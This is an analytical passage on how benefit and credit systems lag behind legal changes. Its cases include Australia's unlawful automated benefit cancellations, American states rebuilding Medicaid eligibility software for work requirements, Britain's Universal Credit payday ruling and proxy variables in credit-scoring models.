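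Penalties look like the weakest of the four explanations, at least in Europe. In 2024, national authorities in the EU imposed only one fine for bad derivatives reporting, of €90,000, yet the data improved greatly over the following year. American fines have been larger. In September 2023 the CFTC ordered three banks to pay more than $50 million in total for swap reporting failures and other violations. But a penalty only gives a firm a reason to act and doesn't supply missing data. The IRS suspended penalties for the new tip and overtime reports because it knew that employers' systems couldn't comply in time.

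Stronger evidence supports test cases, especially when someone outside the firm runs them. The IRS makes companies run set test returns through their software before it accepts electronic returns from them. The French authority's private tests let the researchers replace a 30-year-old compiler without changing people's tax bills. In derivatives, the repository checks every report as it arrives, so a firm that has misunderstood the format finds out almost at once. ESMA's comparison of the two sides of a trade goes further, because it exposes mistakes even when no one knows the correct answer. After one round of these checks, national authorities contacted 86 firms about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported contracts had at least halved for 149 of those problems. ESMA credits the follow-up for much of this improvement, though firms were also getting used to the new rules.

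Tax has a further advantage because withholding is provisional and the annual return settles the account. Even if a payroll program applies an old rule for a whole year, as American ones did in 2025, a worker who files a correct return gets back any excess tax withheld. Most benefit systems have no annual recalculation, so if an outdated program wrongly refuses someone in July, the error isn't automatically corrected the next spring.

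## A change that was never carried into the system: Australia's benefit cancellations

Between April 2022 and July 2024, the Australian government cancelled the benefits of 964 unemployed people under a rule that Parliament had already changed. The software that cancelled them ran on hand-coded rules. The responsible department had asked for the change, and the agency that paid the benefits had queried it. But nobody altered the program or told staff to decide cases differently.

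The fullest account is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The Ombudsman investigates how federal agencies treat the public and can recommend changes, but cannot overturn an agency's decision.

### Demerits and zones

Australians on unemployment benefits usually have to meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for people who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the policy, while the agency Services Australia pays the benefits and imposes the financial penalties. Most job seekers deal with a private company, or "provider", which sets their tasks and records any failure to complete them.

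Everyone starts in the Green Zone. A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit and moves to the Warning Zone. After three demerits in six months, the provider interviews them to check whether the tasks suit their circumstances. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If either check finds that the person can't reasonably meet the requirements, they return to the Green Zone. If Services Australia finds that they can, they enter the Penalty Zone.

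The first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the person loses the benefit altogether, waits four weeks and has to apply again. Three months without a failure takes them back to the Green Zone.

Four weeks is a long time to go without this money. When the Ombudsman reported in August 2025, the main unemployment benefit paid most people between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, which was already below an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult.

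### From "must" to "may"

The power to cancel after a third failure comes from section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. An amendment changed it with effect from 8 April 2022.

| | Before 8 April 2022 | From 8 April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The person has persistently failed to meet obligations and has shown no reasonable excuse | The same |
| Result | "the Secretary must, in accordance with that instrument, determine" that the payment is reduced or cancelled | "the Secretary may determine" that the payment is reduced or cancelled |

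The Secretary is the head of the employment department, but officers at Services Australia made these decisions on the Secretary's behalf. The new wording gave them a second question to answer:

```
Third failure in the Penalty Zone

Old law, and what still happened after April 2022:
  Officer: does the person have a reasonable excuse?
    yes -> payment continues
    no  -> officer records the failure, software cancels

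New law:
  Officer: does the person have a reasonable excuse?
    yes -> payment continues
    no  -> Officer: is cancellation the right response
           in this person's circumstances?
             yes -> cancel
             no  -> payment continues
```

The official notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment with a provider but turns up later that day. The old law required an officer who found no reasonable excuse to cancel the person's benefit, while the new law allowed the officer to decide that cancelling would be an overreaction.

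The software cancelled the payment as soon as the officer recorded the failure, leaving no opportunity to make that choice. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a review commissioned by the government, found no evidence that anyone had ever built room for discretion into the system. Deloitte later agreed to refund part of its fee because its report contained apparent AI errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025). The firm maintained that the errors did not affect its findings, and the Ombudsman separately reached the same conclusion about the lack of discretion.

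A new screen in the software alone would not have solved the problem, because the officers weren't asking the second question either. The department and Services Australia told the Ombudsman that they had not changed any policies, procedures or systems in response to the amendment.

The Ombudsman's formal opinion, which is not a court ruling, was that the two agencies had acted contrary to law. The department accepted all his recommendations. Its secretary at the time, Natalie James, had said more cautiously in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) that the decisions "may not have been validly made". Her successor, Simon Duggan, now calls them unlawful.

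According to the Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions, Australian courts haven't settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. That question doesn't affect these cancellations, because the software hadn't weighed people's circumstances in the officer's place.

### How the change got lost

The department had requested the amendment, so it must have known about it, but it misinterpreted what the change meant. Services Australia already restored a payment immediately if someone gave a good excuse soon after losing it, and the department's policy staff wanted to put that practice on a firmer legal footing by changing "must" to "may". The notes on the bill therefore said that no change to processes was intended.

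The amendment Parliament passed was much broader. It put no limits on when an officer could decline to cancel a benefit, and the same notes said officers could decline whenever a penalty was "otherwise not the appropriate response". Anyone who compared that sentence with the software would have seen a conflict, but the people who knew the law and the people who knew the software relied on each other.

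The policy staff thought the department's lawyers understood that the process was automated, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording would require. The lawyers later told the Ombudsman that the amendment was never designed to support automated decisions. The department did not consider the amendment's legal effect on automatic cancellations.

Services Australia came closest to catching the mistake. In April 2021 it saw a draft of the bill, asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and wrote that a meeting was "critically important". The two agencies discussed the bill within four days. The department then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its own work. Services Australia had asked about the effect of the wording, but it accepted this answer about the department's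 intentions and raised no further concerns. It could not show the Ombudsman any record of its reasoning.

The bill went to Parliament a month later, on 27 May 2021. It was large, this change was a small part of it, and both agencies were short of time. The Ombudsman accepted that the timetable made careful work difficult, but thought it also made Services Australia's question more valuable.

Testing did not expose the problem after the law took effect. The department tested new versions of the software against its business rules, the written instructions for how the system should behave. These rules still reflected the old law, so software that automatically cancelled benefits passed the tests. The Ombudsman found no assurance that the tests compared the software with the statute. Services Australia had a quality check meant to find decisions that legislation didn't support, but its staff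 also believed that the automatic cancellations were lawful.

The department's checks did catch other kinds of fault. Between July 2023 and May 2024 they identified three sets of errors that had affected 1,326 people, mostly by keeping them in the Penalty Zone for too long. Staff had accidentally created one of these errors while fixing another. In each case the software departed from the policy, so someone who knew the policy could see that the result was wrong. With section 42AF(2), the software followed a policy that was out of date.

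The people affected had little chance of spotting the mistake themselves. Services Australia's standard cancellation letter said the person had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement. It gave no further reasons and did not indicate that the officer was supposed to consider anything else. It mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end.

Robodebt, an earlier and larger Australian scandal over automated benefit decisions, used a method that was unlawful from the start. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and used the result to claim that it had overpaid their benefits. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight all year, including while unemployed. The law required the agency to use what people had actually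 earned in each fortnight, and in November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. Robodebt did not lag behind a change in the law, because its calculation had not been correct under any earlier law. The automatic cancellations, by contrast, followed the wording of section 42AF(2) until 8 April 2022, so only those made after that date needed correcting on this ground.

### Ten months from warning to pause

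Outside lawyers discovered the problem in September 2023, while advising the department on a separate matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on it and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024.

The lag lasted almost 27 months. The department was unaware of the problem for about the first 17 months, then knew of at least a risk for nearly ten. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the period, roughly a third came after the lawyers' warning.

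Some delay is defensible, since a department shouldn't suspend part of an Act of Parliament because of a passing remark. The Ombudsman left open whether the department should have acted in September 2023, but he thought the draft advice of March 2024 was enough to act on. The department evidently didn't need certainty, since it stopped the cancellations in July, before it received the final advice in September. An unnecessary pause would also have done much less harm than continuing did, because some people would have kept a benefit for a few extra months, whereas continuing left people without an income.

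The amendment itself probably made it easier to pause the cancellations. In February 2025, InnovationAus' *Govt's employment tech raises legal doubts* reported that James said she had not suspended the whole framework because she couldn't refuse to make decisions that the Act required. The Act had not required the cancellations since April 2022.

James told the Senate that the department had made 985 of these decisions, affecting 964 people, so a few people lost their benefit more than once. Some outlets printed a figure of 9,642 people because they misread the Ombudsman's first report, where a small footnote 2 comes right after 964.

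Cancellations under a different rule, section 42AM, also continued after a pause. This section lets the department cancel a person's benefit if their payment has been suspended and they don't get back in touch with their provider, or meet a similar requirement, within four weeks. The department found that the software was starting the four weeks too early, which gave people two days less to respond, and it paused these cancellations on 24 September 2024. The system still cancelled another 45 people's payments in the last three months of the year. The department told Deloitte that errors in its internal processes had caused this and that it had added daily manual checks. An order to stop an automated process needs to be tested, as a new rule does.

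The department did not publicly announce the pause when it stopped the first group of cancellations. It briefed the Ombudsman on 27 November 2024, and the next day it mentioned the pause in published statistics. James gave the Senate the numbers in February 2025. That month, seven months after the pause, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation.

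### Repairing a decision that nobody made

The department couldn't just rerun the old cases, as it could have for a rule such as an income limit. The correct result for each of the 964 people depended on what an officer would have decided after considering their circumstances, and no officer had considered them.

Those circumstances might have mattered a great deal. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), 24% of those affected had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or a recent traumatic break-up. First Nations people made up 46% of the group, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment services.

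The department's reviewers worked out what a lawful decision would have been. If they thought the officer would have let the person keep the benefit, they recommended compensation of at least the amount the person had lost. Otherwise, the person could send in more information and ask for another review. By 1 December 2025 the department had made 651 recommendations for payment, and 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of benefit.

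This approach has some logic. The government's scheme for compensating people harmed by poor administration is based on each person's actual loss, and a person whose benefit an officer would have cancelled anyway arguably lost nothing through the error. But the approach relies heavily on guesses, made from thin records, about decisions up to three years old. The Ombudsman found that the information that providers passed to Services Australia about job seekers was often minimal and generic.

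He judged the process neither fair nor reasonable, mainly because it made people find old evidence to correct the government's mistake. The department's first letter did not tell them when the cancellation had happened. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of a loan to cover the weeks without benefits, had to make a separate claim.

The reviews also probably didn't save much money. Paying the same average amount for all 985 cancellations would have cost about $1.4 million, roughly $550,000 more than the department had paid by December 2025. Some people would have received money even though a careful officer would have approved their cancellation. That seems acceptable in order to repay everyone quickly, particularly when the government had never given any of them the decision the law required.

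The government has since changed its approach. Its December 2025 budget update included $44 million for the framework. The Point (2026) reported that most of this would go towards human decision-makers and some towards compensation. Since October 2026, the department has sent invitations in batches to the people it thinks most likely to qualify. Anyone else affected can apply without one, and claims can cover financial and non-financial losses. But people still have to make a claim, and some who lost their benefit in 2022 may be hard to find.

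### What has resumed

In August 2026, Duggan's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* set out a staged return. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has confirmed that two parts of the framework restarted on 26 October. Services Australia can again cancel the benefit of someone who doesn't reconnect within four weeks, and people who refuse a suitable job can again have their payments suspended.

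Cancellations and reductions under section 42AF(2) remain paused, as do penalties for losing a job through one's own fault and cancellations for refusing work. The department expects to bring them back in the first quarter of 2027. If it does, officers will start making the decision that Parliament provided for in April 2022, almost five years late.

Duggan told a Senate committee in June that these parts needed "more substantive changes to IT systems, procedures and training", Shepparton News reported. The state of the code helps explain why. Deloitte found that programmers had for years added hard-coded fixes instead of using the system's rules engine, which was designed to hold its rules in one place. This produced thousands of lines of duplicate and conflicting code. Nobody had a complete record linking the code to the rules it carried out, so even a small change meant searching several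 databases by hand.

The government plans to have officers exercise the discretion, which avoids the difficulty of coding it. But the officers will need better information than they had before. Between July and September 2024, 61% of Services Australia's decisions that a job seeker wasn't capable of meeting their requirements rested on facts the person had only just disclosed. People who find it hard to discuss their problems with a stranger on the phone may never disclose them. If their providers haven't recorded those problems either, an officer could consider the new question carefully and still cancel the benefit.

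Welfare groups opposed the October restart. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and four other organisations said jointly that the department hadn't shown its new processes would be lawful. They pointed out that the department had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules now returning, far more than the 985 cancellations under section 42AF(2). One of the five, Economic Justice Australia, estimates from its own analysis that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman has acknowledged concerns about cancellations under section 42AM, but his finding of unlawfulness covers only the 964 people.

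The groups also objected that an important safeguard, the Digital Protections Framework, was missing. The 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may" also required the Secretary to create this set of binding rules on matters such as fairness, bias and privacy in automated employment services. The Act set no deadline, and the department was slow to carry out this change too. It had a draft when the royal commission on Robodebt reported in July 2023, but then put it aside to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman thought the department should have issued the framework and revised it later if necessary. The department consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when the cancellations resumed.

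## Changes delivered late: Medicaid and Universal Credit

Australia's employment department didn't realise that it had to change its software. American states have known since July 2025 that they must change theirs by 1 January 2027, and some have warned that they won't be ready.

States run Medicaid and share its cost with the federal government. Public Law 119-21, which also created the tax deductions for tips and overtime, requires many adults to work, study or volunteer to keep their Medicaid coverage. The requirement mainly affects the about 20 million people who qualify through an optional expansion of Medicaid that 40 states have adopted. A few states had tried similar requirements, but Congress had never imposed one on the whole program, so most state systems had nowhere to record whether someone had met it.

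### What the software must now do

The systems that decide eligibility run on hand-coded rules, which already cover income, household size, residence and immigration status. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, set out the new test in CMS's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026). In simplified form, a state's software has to work through these questions in order:

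```
For each adult in the expansion group:
  1. In an excluded group, such as the medically frail?
       yes -> the requirement does not apply
  2. Otherwise someone the requirement covers?
       no  -> the requirement does not apply
  3. Exception or short-term hardship, such as a hospital stay?
       yes -> treat as compliant
  4. 80 hours of work, study or volunteering in the month?
       yes -> compliant
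       no, or cannot tell -> send a notice, allow 30 days,
                             then refuse or end coverage
```

Most of the work is in collecting the information the test needs. Payroll databases often record pay but not hours, so the law also accepts an income of $580 a month, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. *Assessing the Medicaid Work Requirement Vendor Landscape*, published by CBPP, a think tank that expects eligible people to lose coverage under the policy, lists the rest of the work. Application forms need questions about volunteering and addiction treatment. The system needs links to student records and to medical claims that might show someone is frail. Caseworkers need new screens, and the state has to rewrite its letters. Some vendors offer AI that extracts the hours from an uploaded payslip, so the hand-coded test may use a number produced by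 a trained model.

States also have to build the test into automatic renewals, in which the software confirms from existing data that someone still qualifies, without sending a form. Most vendors had not yet shared designs for this part when CBPP looked at their products. The same law makes states renew expansion adults every six months instead of every twelve, so the new code will run twice a year for each person. People partway through a twelve-month period on 1 January need a separate transition provision, and the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Releases Guidance on 6-Month Medicaid Redeterminations* reports that states may choose between two.

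### Eighteen months to build, seven with the rules

States had almost 18 months between the signing of the law and the deadline. But Congress gave CMS until 1 June 2026 to issue detailed rules, and CMS used all of that time. Any state that waited for the rules would have had seven months to design, build and test its system, so states started coding from the statute and informal federal guidance.

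For example, Congress defined "medically frail" by listing the groups it covers, including people who are blind or disabled, people with substance use disorders and people with serious or complex medical conditions. The table shows what happened to the definition next.

| Date | Event | Who counts as medically frail |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Congress passes the law | People in the listed groups |
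| November 2025 | CMS guidance | Much the same, and medical claims can prove it |
| 1 May 2026 | CMS slides for states | The same |
| 6 May 2026 | CMS tells states not to act on the slides | Unclear |
| 1 June 2026 | CMS rule | People in the listed groups whose condition also significantly impairs their ability to meet the requirement |
| 29 October 2026 | Federal court ruling | People in the listed groups |

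California finished its design on 8 May and was testing it when the rule came out. It had planned to identify frail people mainly from diagnoses in medical claims, but a diagnosis doesn't show whether someone can work. Two days later, Pradhan and Liss (2026) reported in *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* that consultants and patient advocates expected states to throw away months of preparation.

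Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia sued. Klunder (2026) filed sworn statements from state officials on their behalf in *Declaration of Nita K. Klunder*. California's official said the state had already requested about $78 million for system changes and would need more. Five days before the rule came out, the state had warned CMS that a major change of direction could delay it by 18 to 24 months. Arizona's official said the extra cost there would be more than $16 million, which the state budget signed on 13 June didn't include. Arizona's system also didn't take people through separate steps in the order the rule prescribed. These officials were trying to win a lawsuit, but at least the dates are easy to check, and CMS had received California's completed design documents.

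The states asked the court to suspend the disputed parts of the rule while the case went on. The judge refused on 29 July in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Stearns, 2026), pointing out that the federal government would reimburse 90% of the cost of designing and installing the systems, and that Congress, not CMS, had set the tight deadline.

Three months later the same judge struck out the added test for frailty. According to ABC News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty* (2026), he now accepted that expensive changes to the states' systems were a harm that money couldn't repair. He upheld two other restrictions, including one that makes states reject a diagnosis more than a year old, so the states couldn't just return to their May designs.

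Arizona had to settle its requirements by 30 July, the day after the judge refused to suspend the rule. It planned to build and test the system from August to November and release it on 10 December. The ruling of 29 October therefore came near the end of testing, and the test cases for frailty would have used a definition that no longer applied.

### The grace period

On 13 November, 49 days before the deadline, CMS told states they could wait until July to remove anyone. The optional grace period ends on 30 June 2027 (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*), but states must still check from January whether people meet the requirement (ABC News, 2026, *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people*).

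This is a sensible way to introduce software. A state can run the new code on real cases for six months, review the cases of people it would have cut off, and correct the faults before anyone loses coverage. This still counts as a lag as the term is used here, because coverage decisions will follow the old rule for up to 181 days after the effective date, but the regulator has permitted and announced it.

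States have until 11 December to decide. On 20 November, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* (Casolo, 2026) reported that four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to use the extra time. By the end of the month the number was about a dozen, according to *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (ABC News, 2026). Iowa, which was due to start on 1 December, said it would not. The states that sued may have further protection, because the October ruling also gave them a six-month stay of enforcement to allow for errors and delays, according to *AG Campbell Celebrates Major Victory Blocking Implementation Of Unlawful Medicaid Work Requirements* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026), a press release from the winning side.

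Nebraska started in May, and its early results suggest that other states should look for refusals caused by missing information. Of the people subject to the requirement and due for renewal in July and August, more than nine in ten qualified. The state refused to renew 533 others, 43 because they had failed to meet the requirement and most of the rest because they hadn't shown that they were working or exempt. Some of those people probably weren't working, but a system with better data could have settled many of the cases without asking them.

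The work may also be temporary. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and want to reverse the requirement. If they succeed, a state that has spent 18 months adding it could have to take it out.

### What a change costs, and who sets the price

Most states don't maintain their own eligibility systems. For *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*, KFF Health News obtained vendors' cost estimates from five states, which totaled at least $45.6 million.

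| State | Vendor | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Accenture | About $20.3 million | Work requirement and other Medicaid changes |
| Illinois | Deloitte | At least $12 million | Mostly the new law, including a $2 million fixed fee for the work requirement |
| Wisconsin | Deloitte | Nearly $6 million, plus $4.2 million | Medicaid work requirement, plus changes to food stamps |
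| Vermont | Optum | About $1.8 million | Assessing and adding the new health coverage restrictions |
| Kentucky | Deloitte | $1.6 million | First changes only |

The figures can't be compared directly because they cover different work, and several are only a first instalment. Vermont expects to spend $5 million in a single year, including $1.8 million for Optum.

A state signs a multi-year contract with a company to run and maintain its system. Kentucky's current five-year contract with Deloitte is worth more than $157 million, and the company has worked for the state since 2012. When the law changes, the state sends the company a change request. The company works out which parts of the program the new rule affects and replies with an estimate of hours, a price and a delivery date. If the state accepts, the two sign a change order, and the work joins the queue for one of the system's scheduled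 releases.

The state can question the estimate, but it is in a weak position to refuse it. A competitor would have to learn an unfamiliar program before making an offer, and Wisconsin's dates from 1994 and began as a copy of Florida's. Every state faces the same deadline, and a few companies serve many of them, so skilled staff are scarce just when every state needs them. The federal subsidy also gives states less reason to bargain. If the federal government pays 90% of the bill, a state that negotiates $1 million off the price saves only $100,000.

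Iowa's estimates show how much the cost of a change depends on the wording of the rule. In March 2025, Accenture estimated that adding the state's own version of a work requirement would cost up to $7 million. By July, after Congress had passed the federal version along with other Medicaid changes, the estimate had almost tripled. Some of the increase was for extra functions, and outsiders can't tell whether the rest was reasonable.

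A change order can move quickly if the state prioritizes it. Kentucky approved its first changes on an "emergency" basis within days of the law's signing, because some of the new food stamp rules applied almost immediately. But other work then has to wait. A Vermont official told KFF Health News that her department had to drop nearly everything else. CMS has relaxed enforcement of a separate Medicaid rule on grievance procedures, partly to let states concentrate on the new legislation.

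In January 2026 federal officials announced that Deloitte, Accenture, Optum and other contractors had promised discounts through 2028. Vermont found that Optum's discount applied to a separate product, which the state could use only by moving to a new system. CBPP warns that relying on a single vendor may cost more and leave the state with less control. It suggests splitting the work among several vendors, or doing it in-house where a state has enough engineers. This advice is good for the next contract, but a state can hardly replace its main supplier in the middle of an 18-month project.

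Georgia had already shown that a Medicaid program with a work requirement can spend more on administration than on care. The state opened a small Medicaid expansion with an 80-hour rule in July 2023, and fewer than 5,000 people had joined after a year. By March 2025, the GAO found, Georgia had spent $54.2 million on administration and $26.1 million on medical services. Much of the administrative spending went on building the system, which costs about the same whether it serves 5,000 people or 500,000, so larger states should pay far less per person. In 2019 the GAO reviewed five states with similar plans. The states' own estimates of administrative costs ranged from under $10 million in New Hampshire to more than $250 million in Kentucky.

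### The renewal error of 2023

The new requirement relies heavily on automatic renewals, which had already gone wrong once. During the pandemic, Congress paid states extra to keep everyone on Medicaid, and from April 2023 states had to review everyone's eligibility again. Federal rules required them to check existing data first and send a form only if the data didn't show whether a person still qualified. They had to check each person separately because people in the same family face different income limits. A child can usually qualify at a much higher family income than a parent.

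In many states the software judged the household as a unit:

```
What the rule required:
  for each person: data confirm eligibility?
    yes -> renew that person
    no  -> send a form about that person

What many systems did:
  data confirm eligibility for everyone in the household?
    yes -> renew everyone
    no  -> send the household a form
           no reply -> end coverage for everyone
```

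Suppose a mother's pay rises above Medicaid's limit for adults but stays well below the limit for children. The state's data show that her son still qualifies, so the software should renew his coverage without asking the family for anything. The faulty version sent the family a form, and if the mother ignored it, perhaps because she knew she no longer qualified, her son lost his insurance too.

The regulation dated from 2012 and had applied since January 2014, so the lag in the oldest of these systems was more than nine years. CMS wrote to every state about the problem on 30 August 2023 and gave them two weeks to check their software. On 21 September it announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had the fault, and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would get their coverage back.

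The fault stayed hidden for a long time in more than half the states, even though the federal government had paid for most of this software and its auditors regularly reviewed eligibility decisions. This was most likely because each wrongful removal looked like an ordinary failure to return a form. Many families would have applied again and got the child back on Medicaid within weeks, which would have hidden the error further. The fault became visible only when the states put everyone through the same code in about a year.

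The repairs had no single end date. CMS told the affected states to stop removing people in this way until they had a solution. Some rewrote the logic within weeks. Others waited for a new software release, in some places well into 2024, and had staff check cases by hand or extended people's coverage in the meantime. In September 2024 CMS gave states until 31 December 2026 to correct any remaining breaches of the federal renewal rules. The work requirement takes effect the next day, so some states may be repairing the old renewal code while they add the new test to it.

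### Two paydays in one month

Britain's Universal Credit benefit also runs on hand-coded rules. It measures income over an "assessment period" that starts on the same date each month, set by the person's first claim. The software takes wages from employers' payroll reports and originally counted them in whichever period they arrived.

For example, a single mother earns £1,000 a month after tax and is normally paid on the 30th. Her assessment periods run from the 30th to the 29th. In 2020, 30 May was a Saturday, so her employer paid her on Friday the 29th. The period from 30 April to 29 May therefore contained two paydays, and the next contained none.

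This cost her money because parents could earn a certain amount, the work allowance, before their benefit began to fall. In 2020 it was £292 a month for someone who also received help with rent. Each pound above that reduced the benefit by 63p. Over two normal months she would lose

2 × 0.63 × (£1,000 − £292) = £892.08.

With both wages in one period, she lost

0.63 × (£2,000 − £292) = £1,076.04.

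The difference is £183.96, or 63% of the allowance she couldn't use in the month without a payday. Her wages were the same in both cases. She also had to budget for a very small payment one month and a large one the next. (The sums assume that her benefit before deductions was at least £1,076.04. If it was lower, it would have stopped altogether for a month.)

Danielle Johnson, who worked in a school kitchen, lost about £500 a year in this way. She and three other single mothers took the government to court. In January 2019 the High Court held that the government had misread its own regulations, which would mean the software had applied the law wrongly since Universal Credit began in 2013. In *Johnson v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020) the Court of Appeal also ruled for the women, but for a different reason. It thought the software followed the regulations correctly, but that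 the government had acted irrationally by refusing to make an exception to them.

The government's defence rested largely on the system's automation. It argued that Universal Credit could handle millions of claims because the system took the date of each payment from payroll data, so no official had to decide which month a wage belonged to. An exception would require either a costly software change or manual checks, and other groups with inconvenient paydays would then ask for exceptions too. The government also argued that any fixed rule will treat some people harshly.

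English courts very rarely call a minister's decision irrational, and Lady Justice Rose accepted that the threshold was very high, but she found that this case met it. The problem was likely to affect tens of thousands of people, and it was entirely predictable, since monthly salaries are common and employers often pay early when a payday falls on a weekend. Claimants would keep losing money until their payday or assessment period changed. The benefit was meant to reward work and resemble a monthly salary, but the losses gave some claimants a reason to leave a job just to get a different payday. The only considerations against fixing the problem were the cost and inconvenience to the government, and the change would harm nobody else.

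The court left the government to design the solution. Although the department had resisted the change through more than a year of appeals, new regulations came into force relatively quickly, on 16 November 2020, 147 days after the judgment. When two monthly wages fall in the same assessment period, the regulations let the department move one of them into another period to keep the pattern regular.

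The exception is narrow. People paid every four weeks have 13 paydays a year, so one assessment period a year still contains two. In 2021 the Court of Appeal rejected a related challenge from Sharon Pantellerisco, a carer on four-weekly pay. She worked enough hours to earn the amount that would have exempted her from the benefit cap, but in most months her recorded earnings fell just short of it. The court held that the government could rationally keep its monthly test. *Johnson* therefore doesn't establish that a benefit system must adapt to everyone for whom it produces odd results.

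### Should technical difficulty excuse delay?

Agencies that ask for more time can point to food stamps, whose work rules the law of July 2025 also tightened. Most of the country applied the new rules quickly, and by August 2026 participation had fallen by 14% nationally, faster than forecasters expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, and state officials told the Associated Press that their struggle to put the rules in place had driven the drop. Meeting the deadline does not help someone who loses food aid because of a rushed program. It also seems unfair to blame a state for missing a deadline when the federal government changed the specification seven months beforehand and a court changed it again with two months left.

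On the other side, a public body that can plead technical difficulty can suspend laws it finds inconvenient. The difficulty is often partly its own doing, since it chose the system, signed the contract and put off replacing old code. If an agency gets more time with a 30-year-old program than it would with a modern one, it has less reason to modernise. Outsiders also can't easily test the claim that a change is too hard. The British government spent more than a year arguing that it shouldn't have to fix the payday problem, then fixed it in five months.

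It matters who bears the cost of a delay. Under the Medicaid grace period, people keep their insurance while the states test their software, and taxpayers cover the extra expense. In *Johnson*, the claimants covered the cost of the delay out of their wages and benefits. Technical difficulty is a good reason to take longer over the software, but a poor reason to keep taking money or coverage from people who are entitled to it. An agency that can't change its program in time can often still stop it from doing harm by pausing removals or deciding the affected cases by hand.

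Supporters of the work requirement could object that this favours generous rules over strict ones. Congress's decision that some people should lose Medicaid on 1 January does deserve the same respect as a decision to raise a benefit, so a delay of this kind needs a legal basis and an end date. Congress allowed CMS to exempt states temporarily if they were making a good-faith effort to comply, so it expected some of them to be late. But covering someone for too long is easier to put right than wrongly ending their coverage. Six extra months of coverage cost the state a known sum, while a person who loses insurance during cancer treatment may not be able to make up for the missed treatment once the state restores their coverage.

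## Credit scores and other models trained on past decisions

The benefit systems in Australia, the United States and Britain ran on hand-coded rules, which a programmer could find and edit. A lender can't edit a trained credit-scoring model that way. The model estimates how likely someone is to repay by comparing them with past borrowers, and what the old law let lenders consider has shaped how much weight the model gives each fact about that person.

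Deleting a fact that the law no longer allows lenders to use may not help much, because other facts in the data can reveal nearly the same thing. Retraining is also a problem, because the available records show whom lenders accepted, and how those people behaved, under the old rule.

### Removing a forbidden input

Suppose a new law bans lenders from using age, and one lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers. Of the 200 who were under 25, 20% defaulted, compared with 5% of the others. The lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk of default above 10%, so under its old model it refuses everyone under 25.

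The lender deletes age from the records and retrains the model. The only fact left about each borrower is whether they have had a bank account for less than five years. This doesn't itself affect repayment, but most young borrowers have new accounts and most older borrowers don't.

| Bank account | Under 25 | 25 and over | Defaults | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than five years | 180 | 80 | 180 × 0.20 + 80 × 0.05 = 40 | 40 / 260 = 15.4% |
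| Five years or more | 20 | 720 | 20 × 0.20 + 720 × 0.05 = 40 | 40 / 740 = 5.4% |

The new model is not given anyone's age, yet it still refuses 90% of the people under 25. It also refuses 80 older people whose true risk is only 5%. Account age has become a proxy for a person's age, much as engine size could stand in for sex after the *Test-Achats* ruling on insurance.

The lender could delete the proxy too. The model would then assign everyone the average risk of 8%, and everyone would get a loan. But in real data, the age of an account probably helps predict repayment for reasons unrelated to the borrower's age, and the lender would lose that information. A real model may also have dozens of weak proxies that reveal a person's age only in combination.

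Pope and Sydnor (2011) suggested a neater solution in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. The lender trains the model with age included, so that the model attributes the effect of age to age itself. When scoring applicants, the lender then enters the same average age for everyone. In the example, account age would get no weight and everyone would again score 8%. However, a strict ban on using age may forbid the lender from training the model this way.

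### When a score counts as a decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, which holds data on more than 68 million people. SCHUFA predicts whether someone will pay by statistically comparing them with people with similar characteristics. OQ asked to see her data and have some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

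Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. OQ complained to the regulator in 2018, lost, and took the regulator to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing a score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

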